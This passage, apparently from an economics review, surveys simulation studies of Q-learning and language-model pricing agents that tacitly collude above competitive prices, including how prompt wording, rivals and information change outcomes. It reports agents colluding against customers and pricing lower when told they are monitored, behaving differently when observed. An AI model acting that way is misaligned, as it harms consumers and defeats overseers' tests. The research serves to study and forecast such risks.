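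A rival may also lower its price after a cut simply because that is the most profitable reply in the current round. In the standard market, the best single-round reply to a cut to 1.662 is about 1.555. In *Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents*, Arslan, Kim and Xiao (2026) subtracted this ordinary reaction from the reaction they measured. Where agents could see the cut, the ordinary reaction accounted for a third to a half of the apparent punishment in most of their conditions. Their test of whether any learned punishment remained was inconclusive.

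The evidence for punishment is better in simpler markets. In the two-price simulations of *Artificial Collusion*, 41 per cent of runs ended with both sellers playing win-stay lose-shift, a strategy in which a seller charges the high price if both charged the same price last round and the low price otherwise. If one seller cuts its price, both charge the low price for the next round and then return to the high one. *Algorithmic and Human Collusion* (2025) reports that its most successful algorithms also learned this strategy. But 53 per cent of the two-price runs ended in strategy pairs that were not equilibria of any kind, and both sellers charged the high price about 75 per cent of the time, so collusive equilibria cannot explain all the high prices.

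### The most profitable deviation

Punishment sustains a price only if no deviation pays, and a one-round cut is just one of many possible deviations. Freezing the partner makes it possible to find the best one exactly. The partner's table gives a fixed price, f(s), for each state s, where s is the pair of prices from the last round. The deviating agent then faces an ordinary planning problem with 225 states and 15 choices in each. The value of a state under the best plan, V(s), satisfies

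V(s) = the highest value, over all prices p, of π(p, f(s)) + δ × V(p, f(s))

Here π is the profit in this round, and the pair (p, f(s)) is the state at the start of the next round. To solve the equation, a computer sets every V to zero, calculates the right-hand side for each state and price, replaces the old values with the new ones, and repeats. With a discount factor of 0.95, each pass shrinks the remaining error by at least 5 per cent, so a few hundred passes are enough. The best plan is to charge the price with the highest value in each state. The computer can then compare the value of this plan with the value of the agent's current strategy.

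Lopes de Moraes and De Losso did this for all 2,048 agents. The best plan raised an agent's discounted profit by 17.5 per cent on average, with a median of 16.2 per cent. Only 124 agents were already playing their best response, and only one pair had both agents doing so. A seller that earns 32.3 a round at a price of 1.78 would earn about 38 with a 17.5 per cent gain. Full collusion yields only 33.75 a round, so the extra profit has to come from the partner's customers.

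The one-round price cut still lost money in 92 per cent of pairs. Per 100 shoppers, it earned an average of 3.5 extra at first and lost 20.8 in later rounds. These results are compatible because the deviator in the forced-cut test returns to its old table after one round and follows it through the period of low prices, whereas the best plan takes the partner's reactions into account and can keep deviating. The same distinction explains why Calvano and colleagues could find about half of their sessions in equilibrium. As Lopes de Moraes and De Losso read it, the equilibrium check in that study changes a single choice on the usual price path and leaves the agent's later behaviour unchanged.

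Most of their pairs trained for a fixed two million rounds, so stopping early might have caused the gaps. When they retrained five pairs until the policies were stable, as Calvano and colleagues had done, the best plan still gained 10.4 per cent, though five pairs is a small sample.

The agents' reactions therefore seem to discourage simple undercutting but leave opportunities for a seller that plans ahead. A real rival could not read the partner's table and would have to find those opportunities by experiment, so 17.5 per cent measures what is available rather than what a competitor would earn. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso conclude that the high prices last because neither program tries profitable deviations once exploration has faded.

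### Agents that see only their own prices

Eschenbaum and colleagues found one design change that made collusion carry over to new rivals. They let each agent see only its own last price, which reduced the table from 400 rows to 20. In some markets, mainly those with higher costs, these agents still learned to earn well above the Nash profit. When the researchers matched them with new rivals, the agents earned almost the same profits as in training.

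A new rival cannot push an agent into an unfamiliar row of its table if the row depends only on the agent's own past prices. It is less obvious how an agent that ignores its rival can keep its price high. Courthoud (2021), in *Algorithmic Collusion Detection*, attributes this to self-punishment. After the agent cuts its price, its table can lead it to charge more low prices before it returns to a high one, and it learns from the lost profit to avoid the cut.

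This kind of collusion is robust in a narrow sense, since Eschenbaum and colleagues matched restricted agents with other restricted agents. A rival that could see prices and plan could undercut a restricted agent without ever provoking a response. Against a frozen agent that always charged 1.925, it could charge 1.662 and earn 41.17 every round. The restricted agents also did worse when they kept learning after rematching than when they stayed frozen.

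A regulator could stop agents from punishing each other by denying them access to competitors' prices, but the agents might then learn simpler policies that collude with a wider range of partners.

### Agents that keep learning

Calvano and colleagues rematched their programs with learning on and random exploration off. The profit gain fell from 85 per cent to about 20 per cent. It then rose, and the programs settled again in less than a tenth of their original training time, at a somewhat lower profit than before. Profit returned to its original level only when the researchers switched exploration back on. Eschenbaum and colleagues also saw collusion return with continued learning, but judged the process too slow to be feasible in a real market.

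Luo, Schoepflin and Wang (2026) estimate in *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* that recovery in such studies takes roughly 40,000 rounds. A seller that reprices every 15 minutes, the interval they take from Amazon's pricing tool, would need about 14 months to complete that many rounds, and one that reprices daily would need about 110 years.

In the standard market, a profit gain of 20 per cent is worth about 24.6 a round and a gain of 85 per cent about 32.0, so a rematched seller at first earns 7.4 a round less than it did with its old partner. If its profits climbed back evenly over 40,000 rounds at live prices, it would earn about 12 per cent less over that period than under uninterrupted collusion. It would still earn more than the Nash profit throughout, so on these figures a firm would be no worse off waiting for collusion to return than pricing at the Nash level.

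That result is largely due to the favourable list of prices, from which two sellers picking at random would earn about 28 each. *Artificial Collusion* shows that with a list centred on the Nash price, random pricing would earn 22 per cent less than the Nash profit. Sellers that had to experiment while relearning could therefore lose money.

The objection in *Artificial Collusion* that learning takes too long depends on the programs' discount factor. At 0.95 per round, profit earned after round 165 adds less than 0.1 per cent to the discounted total. But a firm that discounts by 5 per cent a year values profit 14 months away at about 95 per cent of profit today. Market changes during those 14 months are a greater obstacle for the firm than discounting.

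Collusion can recover faster if firms choose their agents expecting them to meet unfamiliar rivals. Luo and colleagues trained 1,000 policies in pairs and sorted them by how well they colluded with their partner and how well they held up against a rival that exploited them. Each firm then chose a type of policy and a learning rate for a market that lasted 10,000 rounds, or about three months of 15-minute repricing. The researchers simulated the pairings and looked for equilibria, in which neither firm would want to change its choice. With equal costs, *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* reports a profit gain of about 70 per cent in one equilibrium and about 50 per cent in another. Collusion may have recovered quickly partly because firms could choose a learning rate of 0.5, compared with 0.15 in Calvano and colleagues' main experiment. Unequal costs, a shorter horizon and more pessimistic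 starting values each reduced collusion.

Learning agents also need time with the same rival. Arslan and colleagues randomly assigned agents, which set prices using a small Q-learning table, either to keep one rival throughout training or to change rivals about every 50 rounds. Keeping the same rival raised the profit gain, averaged over training, by 0.27 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.20 to 0.35), and the effect was positive in all 20 comparisons. The effect lasted until training ended after 8,000 rounds when agents could not see their rival's prices, and so could not punish it, but had faded by then when they could see those prices. In a follow-up with a plain Q-learner, having one permanent rival raised the profit gain by 0.23, while having about three raised it by only 0.05, which was not distinguishable from zero.

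### Forecasts for frozen, learning and shared agents

If an agent's owner will freeze it before deployment, the relevant simulation is the one that pairs it with rivals it did not train with. In the standard market, this lowers the forecast price from 20 per cent above the Nash level to about 4 per cent above it. The evidence covers only table-based Q-learners, and language models may respond differently to new rivals. A tester would also need a realistic sample of rivals, including people. In the mixed markets of *Algorithmic and Human Collusion*, outcomes varied greatly because the human sellers used different strategies against the algorithms.

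If the agent keeps learning, a single number is not enough to describe its prices. They would probably start near the competitive level and rise over months, provided that the agent reprices often and keeps facing the same few rivals. Self-play gives some idea of where prices could end up, but the tester also has to forecast whether the market will stay stable long enough for prices to reach that level. Each new competitor or major software update could set the process back.

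Self-play is most informative when competing firms buy their agents from one supplier, because the agents may then have trained together. Luo and colleagues found that jointly trained pairs kept a profit gain above 80 per cent with little or no adaptation. But if a supplier trains two agents against each other and sells each firm a copy of the first, those copies have not trained as partners, so the test should pair two copies of that agent.

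The published version of *Artificial Collusion* (2026) argues that competitors would be unlikely to start the same algorithm at the same moment with the same settings unless they had an explicit cartel agreement. But a common supplier could create much of that alignment without its customers speaking to each other. Eschenbaum and colleagues also see the danger in the coordination of algorithm design before the agents reach the market. To choose the right simulation, an authority would therefore need to know who built the agent and which competitors use the same software.

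## Language-model agents in the same simulated market

A language model has already been trained on a lot of text, so it can set prices without the hundreds of thousands of practice rounds a Q-learner needs. Fish and colleagues tested such models in the standard market, so their results are easy to compare with those for Q-learners.

### What the agent reads and writes

Each round's prompt includes the goal, the unit cost, the market history, the agent's own notes and a price ceiling, described as the most any customer would pay. The researchers drew the ceiling at random between 1.5 and 2.5 times the monopoly price, to keep the model from trying absurd prices. The notes are in two files, one for plans and one for insights.

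*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* uses the same format for the market history and prints a sample. In one round the agent charged 1.60 while a rival charged 1.45, and it sold 33.07 units and earned 19.84. In the next it charged 1.54 against the rival's 1.52, sold 44.60 units and earned 24.08. The model has to work out from entries like these how strongly sales respond to the gap between the two prices.

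The model rewrites both files of notes in every round, so it loses any insight it doesn't copy into the new version. To test whether the notes matter, Fish and colleagues had GPT-4 price a product with no competitor. It settled on the monopoly price in all 12 runs when it kept its notes, but in only 6 when they wiped both files after every round.

They also used this single-seller market to choose a model. GPT-4 found the monopoly price in all three of its runs and, after the first 100 rounds, captured 99 per cent of the possible profit in 96 per cent of rounds. None of the other four candidates reached the monopoly price in any run, and two runs of Claude 2.1 stopped early because the model refused to give pricing advice. This check helps distinguish collusion from mistaken pricing, because if a model can find the monopoly price when it has no rival, a high price against a rival is less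 likely to be a mistake.

### Why the long training period disappears

If each round took five minutes, an average Q-learning session would take about eight years, while a 300-round experiment with language models would take 25 hours. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, the markets that reached a stable price mostly did so within the first 30 rounds. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) compared language models with bandit algorithms in a market for identical products. Bandit algorithms playing each other needed between 100,000 and 10 million rounds to settle near the competitive price. The language models adapted so much faster that they could profit from their opponents' slow learning.

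Unlike a Q-learner, a language model doesn't have to learn the basics of trade by losing money. Fish and colleagues asked agents with an empty market history whether pricing below a competitor typically sells more, and the agents said yes in all 20 trials under each prompt. Asker and colleagues had shown that Q-learners without this knowledge charge far more than those with it. Not knowing that lower prices sell more is therefore a much weaker explanation for high prices among language models.

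A Q-learner's policy fits the partner it trained with, which is a problem when it faces an unfamiliar rival. Two language models instead start round one with empty notes and no shared history of play, so a 300-round simulation of them is closer to a real launch in that respect than a simulation of trained Q-learners is. But both sellers in these experiments usually run the same model on the same prompt, and real competitors may not.

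### Two prompts and two price levels

In Fish and colleagues' main experiment, every prompt begins with the same paragraph, which asks for help setting a price and makes long-run profit the top priority, and then has one of two endings. The first, called the profit prompt here, tells the agent to explore many strategies but "not take actions which undermine profitability". The second, the sales prompt, permits risky or aggressive experiments and adds that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold". Neither mentions cooperation, retaliation or price wars.

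The researchers ran GPT-4 against itself 21 times with each prompt in December 2023 and January 2024, and averaged the last 50 of 300 rounds. Prices were above the Nash level under both prompts. With the sales prompt, the average price was 1.689 and the average profit was 28.62, a profit gain of 0.55. With the profit prompt, prices were clearly higher, in some runs above the monopoly price, and profits came close to the monopoly level. Profits can be close to that level even when prices exceed the monopoly price, because profit changes little near its peak. Two sellers that both charge 2.00 instead of the monopoly price of 1.925 still earn 33.3 each, against a maximum of 33.75.

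This is an old model, so the exact levels are now mainly of historical interest. The more lasting finding is that a change of wording most managers would consider harmless moved the price so much. The sales prompt gave the agents no new information, since agents with the profit prompt also answered that lower prices sell more. The gap remained when the researchers added small random shocks to demand, and a similar but statistically weaker gap appeared when they gave one firm a better product. They also tried two prompts in an auction in which two bidders compete for an item and the winner pays its own bid. Bidders reminded that low bids mean low payments earned 11.5 per cent of the item's value on average, compared with 0.6 per cent for bidders reminded that high bids win more often.

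In theory, impatient firms find collusion harder to sustain. To test this, the researchers rewrote the sales prompt to say that earlier profit is always preferable to later profit. Over 12 runs, the average price was 1.685, practically the same as before. This result is consistent with the theory, because a grim-trigger strategy can sustain the monopoly price in this market at any discount factor above 0.39, and a seller can prefer early profit and still be far more patient than that. The prompt gave no discount factor, so the experiment can't show whether the agents ignored the instruction or discounted later profit only slightly.

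### Implanting a plan to avoid price wars

Agents with the profit prompt wrote more often in their plans that they wanted to avoid a price war. That could be a cause of their high prices, or the two could merely occur together. Researchers can test this directly in a simulation by returning to any round of a finished run, changing one agent's notes and letting it choose its price again.

Fish and colleagues took three sentences about avoiding price wars from plans written under the profit prompt. They went back to rounds 2 to 13 of all 42 runs, replaced one agent's plans with one of the sentences, erased its insights and recorded the price it then set. Repeating this for each sentence and both agents gave 3,024 new prices to compare with the originals.

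The implanted sentences raised the price by 0.039 on average, a little under a tenth of the distance from the Nash price to the monopoly price. The increase was 0.058 under the sales prompt and 0.020 under the profit prompt. The researchers take the smaller increase as a sign that the profit prompt had already made its agents inclined to avoid price wars. In a second test, they implanted sentences about undercutting the competitor, and the price fell by 0.038.

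The implanted text must have affected the price, because the price moved in opposite directions in the two tests even though both also erased the agent's insights. The erasure might still account for some of the change. It is harder to judge how much of the high price such text explains, because the experiment measured only the next price, not where the market would have ended up, and only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the agents' plans mentioned a price war.

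The researchers also looked for reward and punishment in the prices themselves, by estimating how each price depends on the two prices of the previous round:

price now = constant + γ × own last price + δ × rival's last price

A positive δ means that an agent lowers its price after its rival does, and γ measures how slowly the price returns. γ was 0.48 and δ was 0.10 under the profit prompt, compared with 0.28 and 0.02 under the sales prompt. Reactions were stronger and lasted longer where prices were higher, as one would expect if punishment kept prices high.

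The reactions are small, though. Suppose both sellers charge 1.925 and one cuts to 1.662 for a single round, which earns it an extra 7.4. With a δ of 0.10, the other seller's next price is about 0.027 lower, and the effect then roughly halves each round. The seller that cut its price would lose only about 2.6 over all later rounds, so the cut would be profitable. The estimates describe average reactions to ordinary price movements, and a large, sudden cut might provoke a stronger reaction. Still, the estimates don't establish that retaliation made undercutting unattractive.

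The link between reactions and prices also did not hold up in another model. In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, Garra (2026) repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1 and made the same estimates. Prices were again higher under the profit prompt, but this time δ was lower under that prompt (0.08) than under the sales prompt (0.17).

Agents' stated reasoning has generally been an unreliable sign of how they price. Lee and Park (2026) found this across nine models in *Faithful yet Collusive*, and *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* found the same for a small DeepSeek model.

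### From GPT-4 to newer models

In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the profit-prompt runs with GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released two months earlier, and set it to reason at length before answering. Over 21 runs, the average price was 1.79, or 22 per cent above the Nash price, and the average profit was 27.19. The price index was about 0.70 and the profit gain 0.43. The median price was lower, at 1.72, and the median profit was higher, at 29.19. A few runs with very high prices and poor sales would produce this pattern, so the average price probably overstates how well the agents coordinated. GPT-5.2 is much more capable than GPT-4 and still charged well above the competitive level, but its profits were further from the monopoly level. The researchers did not run the sales prompt on GPT-5.2, so the effect of wording on that model is unknown.

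Garra ran both prompts on DeepSeek-V3.1, 21 times each. With the profit prompt, 76 per cent of runs ended above the Nash price, but only about 5 per cent ended above the monopoly price. With the sales prompt, the average price was slightly below the Nash price, whereas GPT-4 had a price index of 0.48 when given the same sentence about selling more at lower prices.

*Who Leads and Who Collects* kept the prompt fixed and changed the model. In each run, four sellers using the same model played 200 rounds with a shortened version of the profit prompt. Each model had 20 runs. With four sellers, the Nash price is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05.

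| Model run by all four sellers | Average price | Average profit gain |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.91 | 0.79 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 2.29 | 0.72 |
| DeepSeek (cheapest version) | 1.51 | 0.24 |
| GPT-5 nano | 2.62 | −0.15 |

GPT-5 nano's profit gain is negative mainly because its prices drifted above the monopoly level, not because its agents competed. Results also varied widely between runs, which the averages don't show. Half of the DeepSeek runs ended near the Nash price and the other half between about 1.6 and 2.2. Four of the 20 Gemini runs settled at 3.00, every Gemini agent's opening price.

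These agents rarely retaliated once prices had settled. After round 30, across all the markets in the study, Claude agents lowered their price in the round after a new undercut 18 per cent of the time, and Gemini agents 22 per cent. In the four-seller market, a firm that cuts to 1.50 while the others stay at the monopoly price raises its profit by about 70 per cent. With so little retaliation, a rival willing to undercut could easily exploit such a high price, but copies of the same model mostly did not undercut.

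High prices have also appeared outside the standard market. Bichler and colleagues had agents like those of Fish and colleagues sell identical products. In that market the cheaper seller wins every customer, so the Nash price is close to cost, but the agents still kept prices high. In *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (Deshpande and Jacobson, 2026), firms choose how much to produce and the market sets the price, which at times reached twice the Nash level.

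### Telling agents that someone is watching

Because wording can raise prices unintentionally, a firm or an authority might hope to use it to lower them. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* tested this on a 7-billion-parameter model trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1. The model writes out a long chain of reasoning before each answer, so the experiment left out the files of notes. Each run began with a round of prices within 0.05 of the Nash price, to see whether prices would stay there or rise. The study averaged all 300 rounds over 20 runs, whereas Fish and colleagues used only the last 50 rounds.

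| Added to the instruction to maximise profit | Average price | Profit gain, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.669 | 0.44 ± 0.14 |
| The government monitors your behaviour | 1.619 | 0.28 ± 0.18 |
| The government monitors your thoughts | 1.716 | 0.44 ± 0.23 |
| The government monitors both | 1.566 | 0.28 ± 0.15 |
| Avoid collusion | 1.900 | 0.19 ± 0.28 |
| Avoid collusion, with a definition of a cartel | 2.068 | 0.01 ± 0.35 |
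| Collude with your competitor | 1.782 | 0.61 ± 0.10 |

The profit gain fell from 0.44 to 0.28 with the warning about monitored behaviour. With 20 runs for each prompt, the 95 per cent interval for the drop is roughly −0.06 to 0.39, so it could be due to chance. When the prompt hinted that firms do well to raise prices together, the profit gain rose from 0.32 without a warning to 0.37 with a warning about behaviour and 0.62 with a warning about thoughts.

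Garra found a similar drop in DeepSeek-V3.1. Under the profit prompt, a notice that the market was supervised reduced the price index from 0.57 to 0.24, though six of the seven runs remained above the Nash price. Under the sales prompt, the same notice slightly raised prices, which had been too low to cause concern. If the effect is real, an agent that is told it is being tested will tend to charge lower prices than it would unobserved.

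Telling the agents to avoid collusion raised the average price from 1.669 to 1.900, higher than when they were told to collude, and lowered their profits. The lower profit gain therefore reflects overpricing rather than competition. Customers paid 29 per cent more than the competitive price, yet a firm that wrote this instruction could cite it as proof of good intentions.

The most likely explanation is that the small model prices badly when its prompt becomes more complicated. With no competitor, it earned 72 per cent of the maximum profit, whereas GPT-4 earned 99 per cent in nearly every late round. It earned more, 88 per cent, when the researchers asked it to maximise demand instead of profit. When they replaced the words for price, profit and quantity with letters, two competing agents charged an average of 2.83, almost twice the Nash price, which greatly reduced their profit. Because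 the model makes such errors, it may charge 1.669 partly because it has misjudged the market. The profit gain of 0.44 in the default result is therefore weaker evidence of tacit collusion than it appears.

GPT-5.4, a far more capable model, behaved quite differently in the same experiment. With the plain profit instruction, its average price was 1.554 and its profit gain was 0.20. When a single sentence in the prompt told it to avoid collusion, its price fell to 1.474, almost exactly the Nash price, and its profit gain fell to 0.00 ± 0.04. Adding the definition of a cartel or a reference to penalties made no further difference.

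### How far these results support a forecast

When two copies of a language model compete in this market and the prompt mentions only profit, prices tend to end up above the Nash level. This prediction has held up fairly well across models from different developers and generations, with and without notes, and from different starting prices. An authority that knew only that two sellers planned to use such agents would have good reason to expect simulated prices above the competitive benchmark. Real prices might not follow, because all of these simulated markets leave out most of what real sellers face.

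The size of the increase is much less predictable. In the two-seller market, prompts focused on profit led to average prices of 1.55 with GPT-5.4, 1.67 with the small DeepSeek-R1 model, 1.73 in Garra's runs at the standard price scale and 1.79 with GPT-5.2. These prices are 5 to 22 per cent above the Nash price, and GPT-4's were higher still. The experiments also differ in their prompts, notes and starting points, so the model is not the only reason for the spread. Changing the prompt for a single model can affect the price even more. Switching DeepSeek-V3.1 from the profit prompt to the sales prompt lowered its price from 1.73 to 1.40, a larger difference than the gap between the highest and lowest of the four averages.

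Even the direction of an effect may differ between models. The profit prompt led to higher prices than the sales prompt in both models tested with the two prompts, but the instruction to avoid collusion raised prices in the small DeepSeek model and lowered them in GPT-5.4. The number of sellers, whose effect economic theory predicts, is a safer guide, but only when comparing markets that use the same model. Adding a third seller reduced the small DeepSeek model's profit gain from 0.44 to 0.15, while four sellers running Claude Haiku 4.5 reached 0.79.

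A useful forecast of the price level therefore has to use the firm's own model and exact prompt, and it goes out of date when the developer replaces the model. Fish and colleagues suggest that future models might learn from published papers and court cases about collusion and price less competitively. Their experiments all run for 300 rounds, which is less than two weeks for a shop that changes its prices every hour.

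Within those limits, a tester can reduce the effect of chance by running more simulations. Twenty runs measured the small DeepSeek model's profit gain to within ±0.14, and narrowing that to ±0.05 would take about 150. This is affordable, at least with cheaper models, since Garra spent roughly $100 on an entire set of experiments. A firm could repeat the test each time it rewrote the prompt.

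## How results change with rivals and deployment settings

More runs reduce the effect of chance, but they don't help if the simulated rivals differ from those the agent will face. In a real market, one seller's agent may run on a Google model and see every competitor's price, while a rival's agent runs on an OpenAI model and sees only its own sales. Simulations require assumptions about which model each agent uses and what information it has, and changing these assumptions can change the simulated price substantially.

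### Patience, data and the number of sellers

Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, put agents built on a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model into the standard market and changed one feature of the line-up at a time. Each prompt gives a discount factor of 0.95 for patient agents or zero for impatient ones, for whom only the current round's profit counts. The researchers ran each line-up ten times, ending a run once all prices had stayed within 5 per cent of each other for 100 rounds, or after 1,000 rounds.

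| Sellers | Average price | Above the two-seller Nash price | Rounds until prices settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 1.801 | 22% | 195 |
| Two impatient agents | 1.472 | 0% | 159 |
| One patient and one impatient agent | 1.619 | 10% | 141 |
| Two patient agents, only one of which sees its rival's prices | 1.576 | 7% | 151 |
| Patient agent and frozen Q-learner | 1.506 | 2% | never |
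| Patient agent and Q-learner that keeps learning | 1.583 | 8% | never |
| Large (32B) and small (14B) model, both patient | 1.775 | 21% | 458 |
| Three patient agents | 2.000 | 36% | 208 |
| Four patient agents | 1.632 | 11% | 542 |
| Five patient agents | 1.514 | 3% | never |

When prices never settled, the table gives the lowest price in the final round, so the average price was somewhat higher. Even so, the forecast price for a patient agent in a two-seller market ranges from 2 to 22 per cent above the Nash price, depending on the rival and the data.

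The last three rows need a correction, because the percentages compare every market with the Nash price for two sellers. More sellers lower the Nash price and raise the monopoly price. With the same demand formula, the benchmarks for each market are:

| Sellers | Nash price | Monopoly price | Agents' price | Above own Nash price | Price index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 1.473 | 1.925 | 1.801 | 22% | 0.73 |
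| Three | 1.370 | 2.000 | 2.000 | 46% | 1.00 |
| Four | 1.331 | 2.054 | 1.632 | 23% | 0.42 |
| Five | 1.312 | 2.097 | 1.514 | 15% | 0.26 |

With three agents, prices therefore reached exactly the monopoly level, and with five they were still at least 15 per cent above the competitive level. Collusion weakens from three sellers to five, as theory predicts, but much less than the fall from 36 to 3 per cent suggests. The rise from two sellers to three contradicts the theory. It also differs from the result for the small DeepSeek model described earlier, whose profit gain fell when a third seller joined.

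### Where the theory matched

Keppo and colleagues chose patience and data access because the theory of repeated games predicts that both matter. A grim-trigger strategy works only if both sellers are patient, so one impatient seller is enough to break the arrangement. Data access matters because a seller can punish only the price cuts it notices. If it notices a cut with probability ρ, its rival keeps the price up only if the rival's discount factor satisfies

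δ ≥ (D − C) / (D − C + ρ(C − N))

where C, D and N are again the collusive, deviation and Nash profits. In the standard market, the threshold rises from 0.39 when the seller notices every cut to 0.56 when it notices half of them and to 0.87 when it notices a tenth.

The experimental results matched the direction of both predictions. Two impatient agents charged almost exactly the Nash price. This experiment goes further than the test of impatience by Fish and colleagues, who gave their agents no discount factor.

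The theory predicts the size of the effects less accurately. When one agent could no longer see the other seller's prices, the average price fell from 1.80 to 1.58. The effect should have been small, because at a discount factor of 0.95 a rival that noticed just one price cut in thirty could still sustain the monopoly price. The less informed agent could also see its own sales, which would drop from 36.5 units to 21.7 if its rival undercut the monopoly price. With one impatient seller, the agents charged 10 per cent more than the Nash price, although the theory rules out any price above it.

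Ordinary price leadership, with no threat of punishment, could explain most of that 10 per cent, so it may not be collusion. Suppose the impatient seller always gives the most profitable single-round reply to the last price it saw. A patient seller then does best by holding its price at about 1.64, because the rival replies with about 1.54 instead of the Nash price of 1.47. The patient seller earns 23.7 a round, compared with 22.3 at the Nash price, and the average price is 8 per cent above the Nash level. For comparison, in the run that Keppo and colleagues describe in detail, the patient agent charged 1.65 and the impatient one 1.60.

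The result for unequal data has a similar explanation. In the run shown, the less informed agent settled on 1.60 early and stayed there, while the better informed agent charged 1.55. The most profitable reply to a fixed price of 1.60 is about 1.53. The apparent weakening of collusion could therefore be one seller that has stopped adjusting its price and another that takes advantage of it.

### Different algorithms and model sizes

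The Q-learner in these experiments had trained with another Q-learner before it met the language model. Frozen Q-learners usually stop colluding when they face an unfamiliar rival (see the section on rematching), so a price only 2 per cent above the Nash level is unsurprising. Keppo and colleagues attribute the low price to the Q-learner's inability to interpret the language model's attempts to cooperate. A simpler possible explanation is that the Q-learner was poorly trained. Its exploration rate shrank a thousand times faster than in Calvano and colleagues' main experiment, giving it about 250 random choices in total, compared with 250,000 in theirs. A well-trained Q-learner might have produced a different price.

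If the result holds generally, it would fit the German fuel market. Keppo and colleagues note that margins there rose only when all local competitors had adopted pricing algorithms.

When the agents' models differed in size, prices took more than twice as long to settle but ended at almost the same level. In the run shown, the 32B agent held its price at about 1.82 for more than 300 rounds while the 14B agent experimented with higher prices. Once the 14B agent had settled at 1.80 to 1.85, the 32B agent moved to 1.75 and took the larger share of sales. An authority therefore can't assume that collusion will fail just because one seller has a weaker model.

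Keppo and colleagues repeated some line-ups with GPT-5-mini, using five runs each. Two patient agents charged 57 per cent more than the Nash price, a patient and an impatient agent charged 36 per cent more, and a pair with unequal data charged 42 per cent more. Keppo and colleagues conclude that differences between sellers again weakened collusion. Judged by profit, however, the two mixed pairs seem to have colluded more successfully, even at their lower prices. The patient pair's average price was 2.31, far above the monopoly price, and two sellers that both charge this much earn only 23.9 each, barely more than the Nash profit. They would each earn 33.3 at the average price of the patient and impatient pair, and 31.8 at that of the pair with unequal data, both close to the monopoly profit of 33.75.

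GPT-5-mini could also price too low. Two impatient agents charged 1.05, just above cost, although a seller interested only in the current round should charge about 1.47. Telling two patient agents to avoid collusion had the same effect. The same kind of instruction raised prices in the small DeepSeek model and brought GPT-5.4 to the Nash price, so its effect differed across the three models.

Fish and colleagues report that prices stay above the competitive level when the two firms use different pricing agents. This is mostly compatible with Keppo and colleagues' finding that collusion is fragile, because the two papers use different comparisons. Fish and colleagues compare mixed pairs with competitive sellers, whereas Keppo and colleagues compare them with two identical, patient agents. In the DeepSeek experiments, every mixed pair also priced above the Nash level. Both papers therefore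 lead to the same prediction that prices will exceed the competitive level, but estimating the size of the increase requires knowing how the real sellers differ.

### What the agent sees and how it answers

A firm also decides what data its agent receives, how often the agent runs and what form its answers take. Bichler and colleagues tested these choices in a market with identical goods. The unit cost is 0.10, buyers pay at most 0.36, and all 1,000 of them buy from the cheapest seller. When sellers choose from a list of 21 prices, two competitive sellers end up charging 0.126 or less.

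Most conventional learning programs do compete in this market, but even for them the forecast depends on the pairing. Bichler and colleagues paired seven of them in every combination, including with themselves, for ten million rounds. Of the 28 pairings, 25 ended at competitive prices. The clearest exception was two copies of UCB (upper confidence bound), a program that adds a bonus to the estimated profit of any price it has rarely tried. They ended at a price of 0.343, close to the most that buyers would pay. The other two exceptions involved PPO, a reinforcement learner that uses a neural network, although two copies of PPO competed.

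The language-model agents in these experiments ran on Gemini 3 Flash. A "point-price" agent works like those of Fish and colleagues: it reads the raw record of the last 100 rounds, including its rival's prices, and sets one price every round. A "distribution" agent runs only every 25 or 50 rounds. It reads a summary of how much it sold and earned at each of its own prices, but doesn't see its rival's prices, and assigns a probability to each price on the list. Ordinary software then draws a price from those probabilities each round. This design needs far fewer calls to the model, so a firm might well choose it just to save money.

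Two point-price agents left buyers with 15 per cent of the gains from trade, which corresponds to an average price of about 0.32. Two distribution agents left buyers with 95 per cent, or an average price of about 0.11.

To find which part of the design mattered, the researchers returned to the standard market and changed the point-price agent step by step, with five runs for each version. Making it answer with probabilities left prices near the monopoly level. Hiding the rival's prices roughly halved the price index, and so did replacing the raw record with a summary. Runs with less information varied widely, so the sizes of these effects are approximate. With all the changes together, the index fell to 0.13, or a price of about 1.53. The model and the profit-focused goal stayed the same throughout, so a tester who knew only the model's name and the prompt's instructions could forecast either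 almost full collusion or almost none.

An authority could try to prevent collusion by hiding competitors' prices from pricing agents. This worked when both sellers had the restricted design, but not when their designs differed. Bichler and colleagues paired a point-price agent with an agent that answered with probabilities every round. When both could see prices, their prices settled near the 0.36 limit. When the second agent could not see its rival's prices, the average price fell only to 0.26, still twice the competitive level. The second agent learned from its own sales that high prices were profitable, because its rival kept returning to them, and it earned 71 per cent of the profit. Each of these results comes from a single run, so the outcomes are possible but not necessarily typical.

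The type of rival mattered just as much for the point-price agent. One rival was a simple rule that raises its price a step after a sale and lowers it a step after a round without one. The agent matched its price from the third round on, both kept selling, and by round 21 both had reached the highest price buyers would pay. Another was a fast learner that calculates what every price would have earned. It stayed just below the agent's price and took 71 per cent of the profit, until the agent gave up its high price and both fell to about 0.19. Each of these results also comes from a single run.

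### Markets that mix commercial models

*Who Leads and Who Collects* tested mixtures of four inexpensive commercial models in a market with four sellers. In most of the mixed markets, two sellers used one model and two used another. Each market had 20 runs. If mixing made no difference, each mixed market's profit gain would equal its models' average gain in the single-model markets described earlier.

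| Models in the market | Profit gain expected from averaging | Actual profit gain | Average price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini and Claude | 0.76 | 0.92 | 2.08 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | 0.48 | 0.73 | 1.82 |
| Claude and DeepSeek | 0.52 | 0.33 | 1.56 |
| Gemini and GPT-5 nano | 0.29 | 0.35 | 2.06 |
| Claude and GPT-5 nano | 0.32 | −0.04 | 1.55 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-5 nano | 0.04 | −0.11 | 1.55 |
| One seller with each model | 0.40 | 0.02 | 1.41 |

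Averaging the results of single-model tests would have given predictions that were too high in some cases and too low in others. But results vary so much between runs that most of the differences could be due to chance. After correction for seven comparisons, only the drop in the four-model market remains significant, and only on one of the two statistical tests used.

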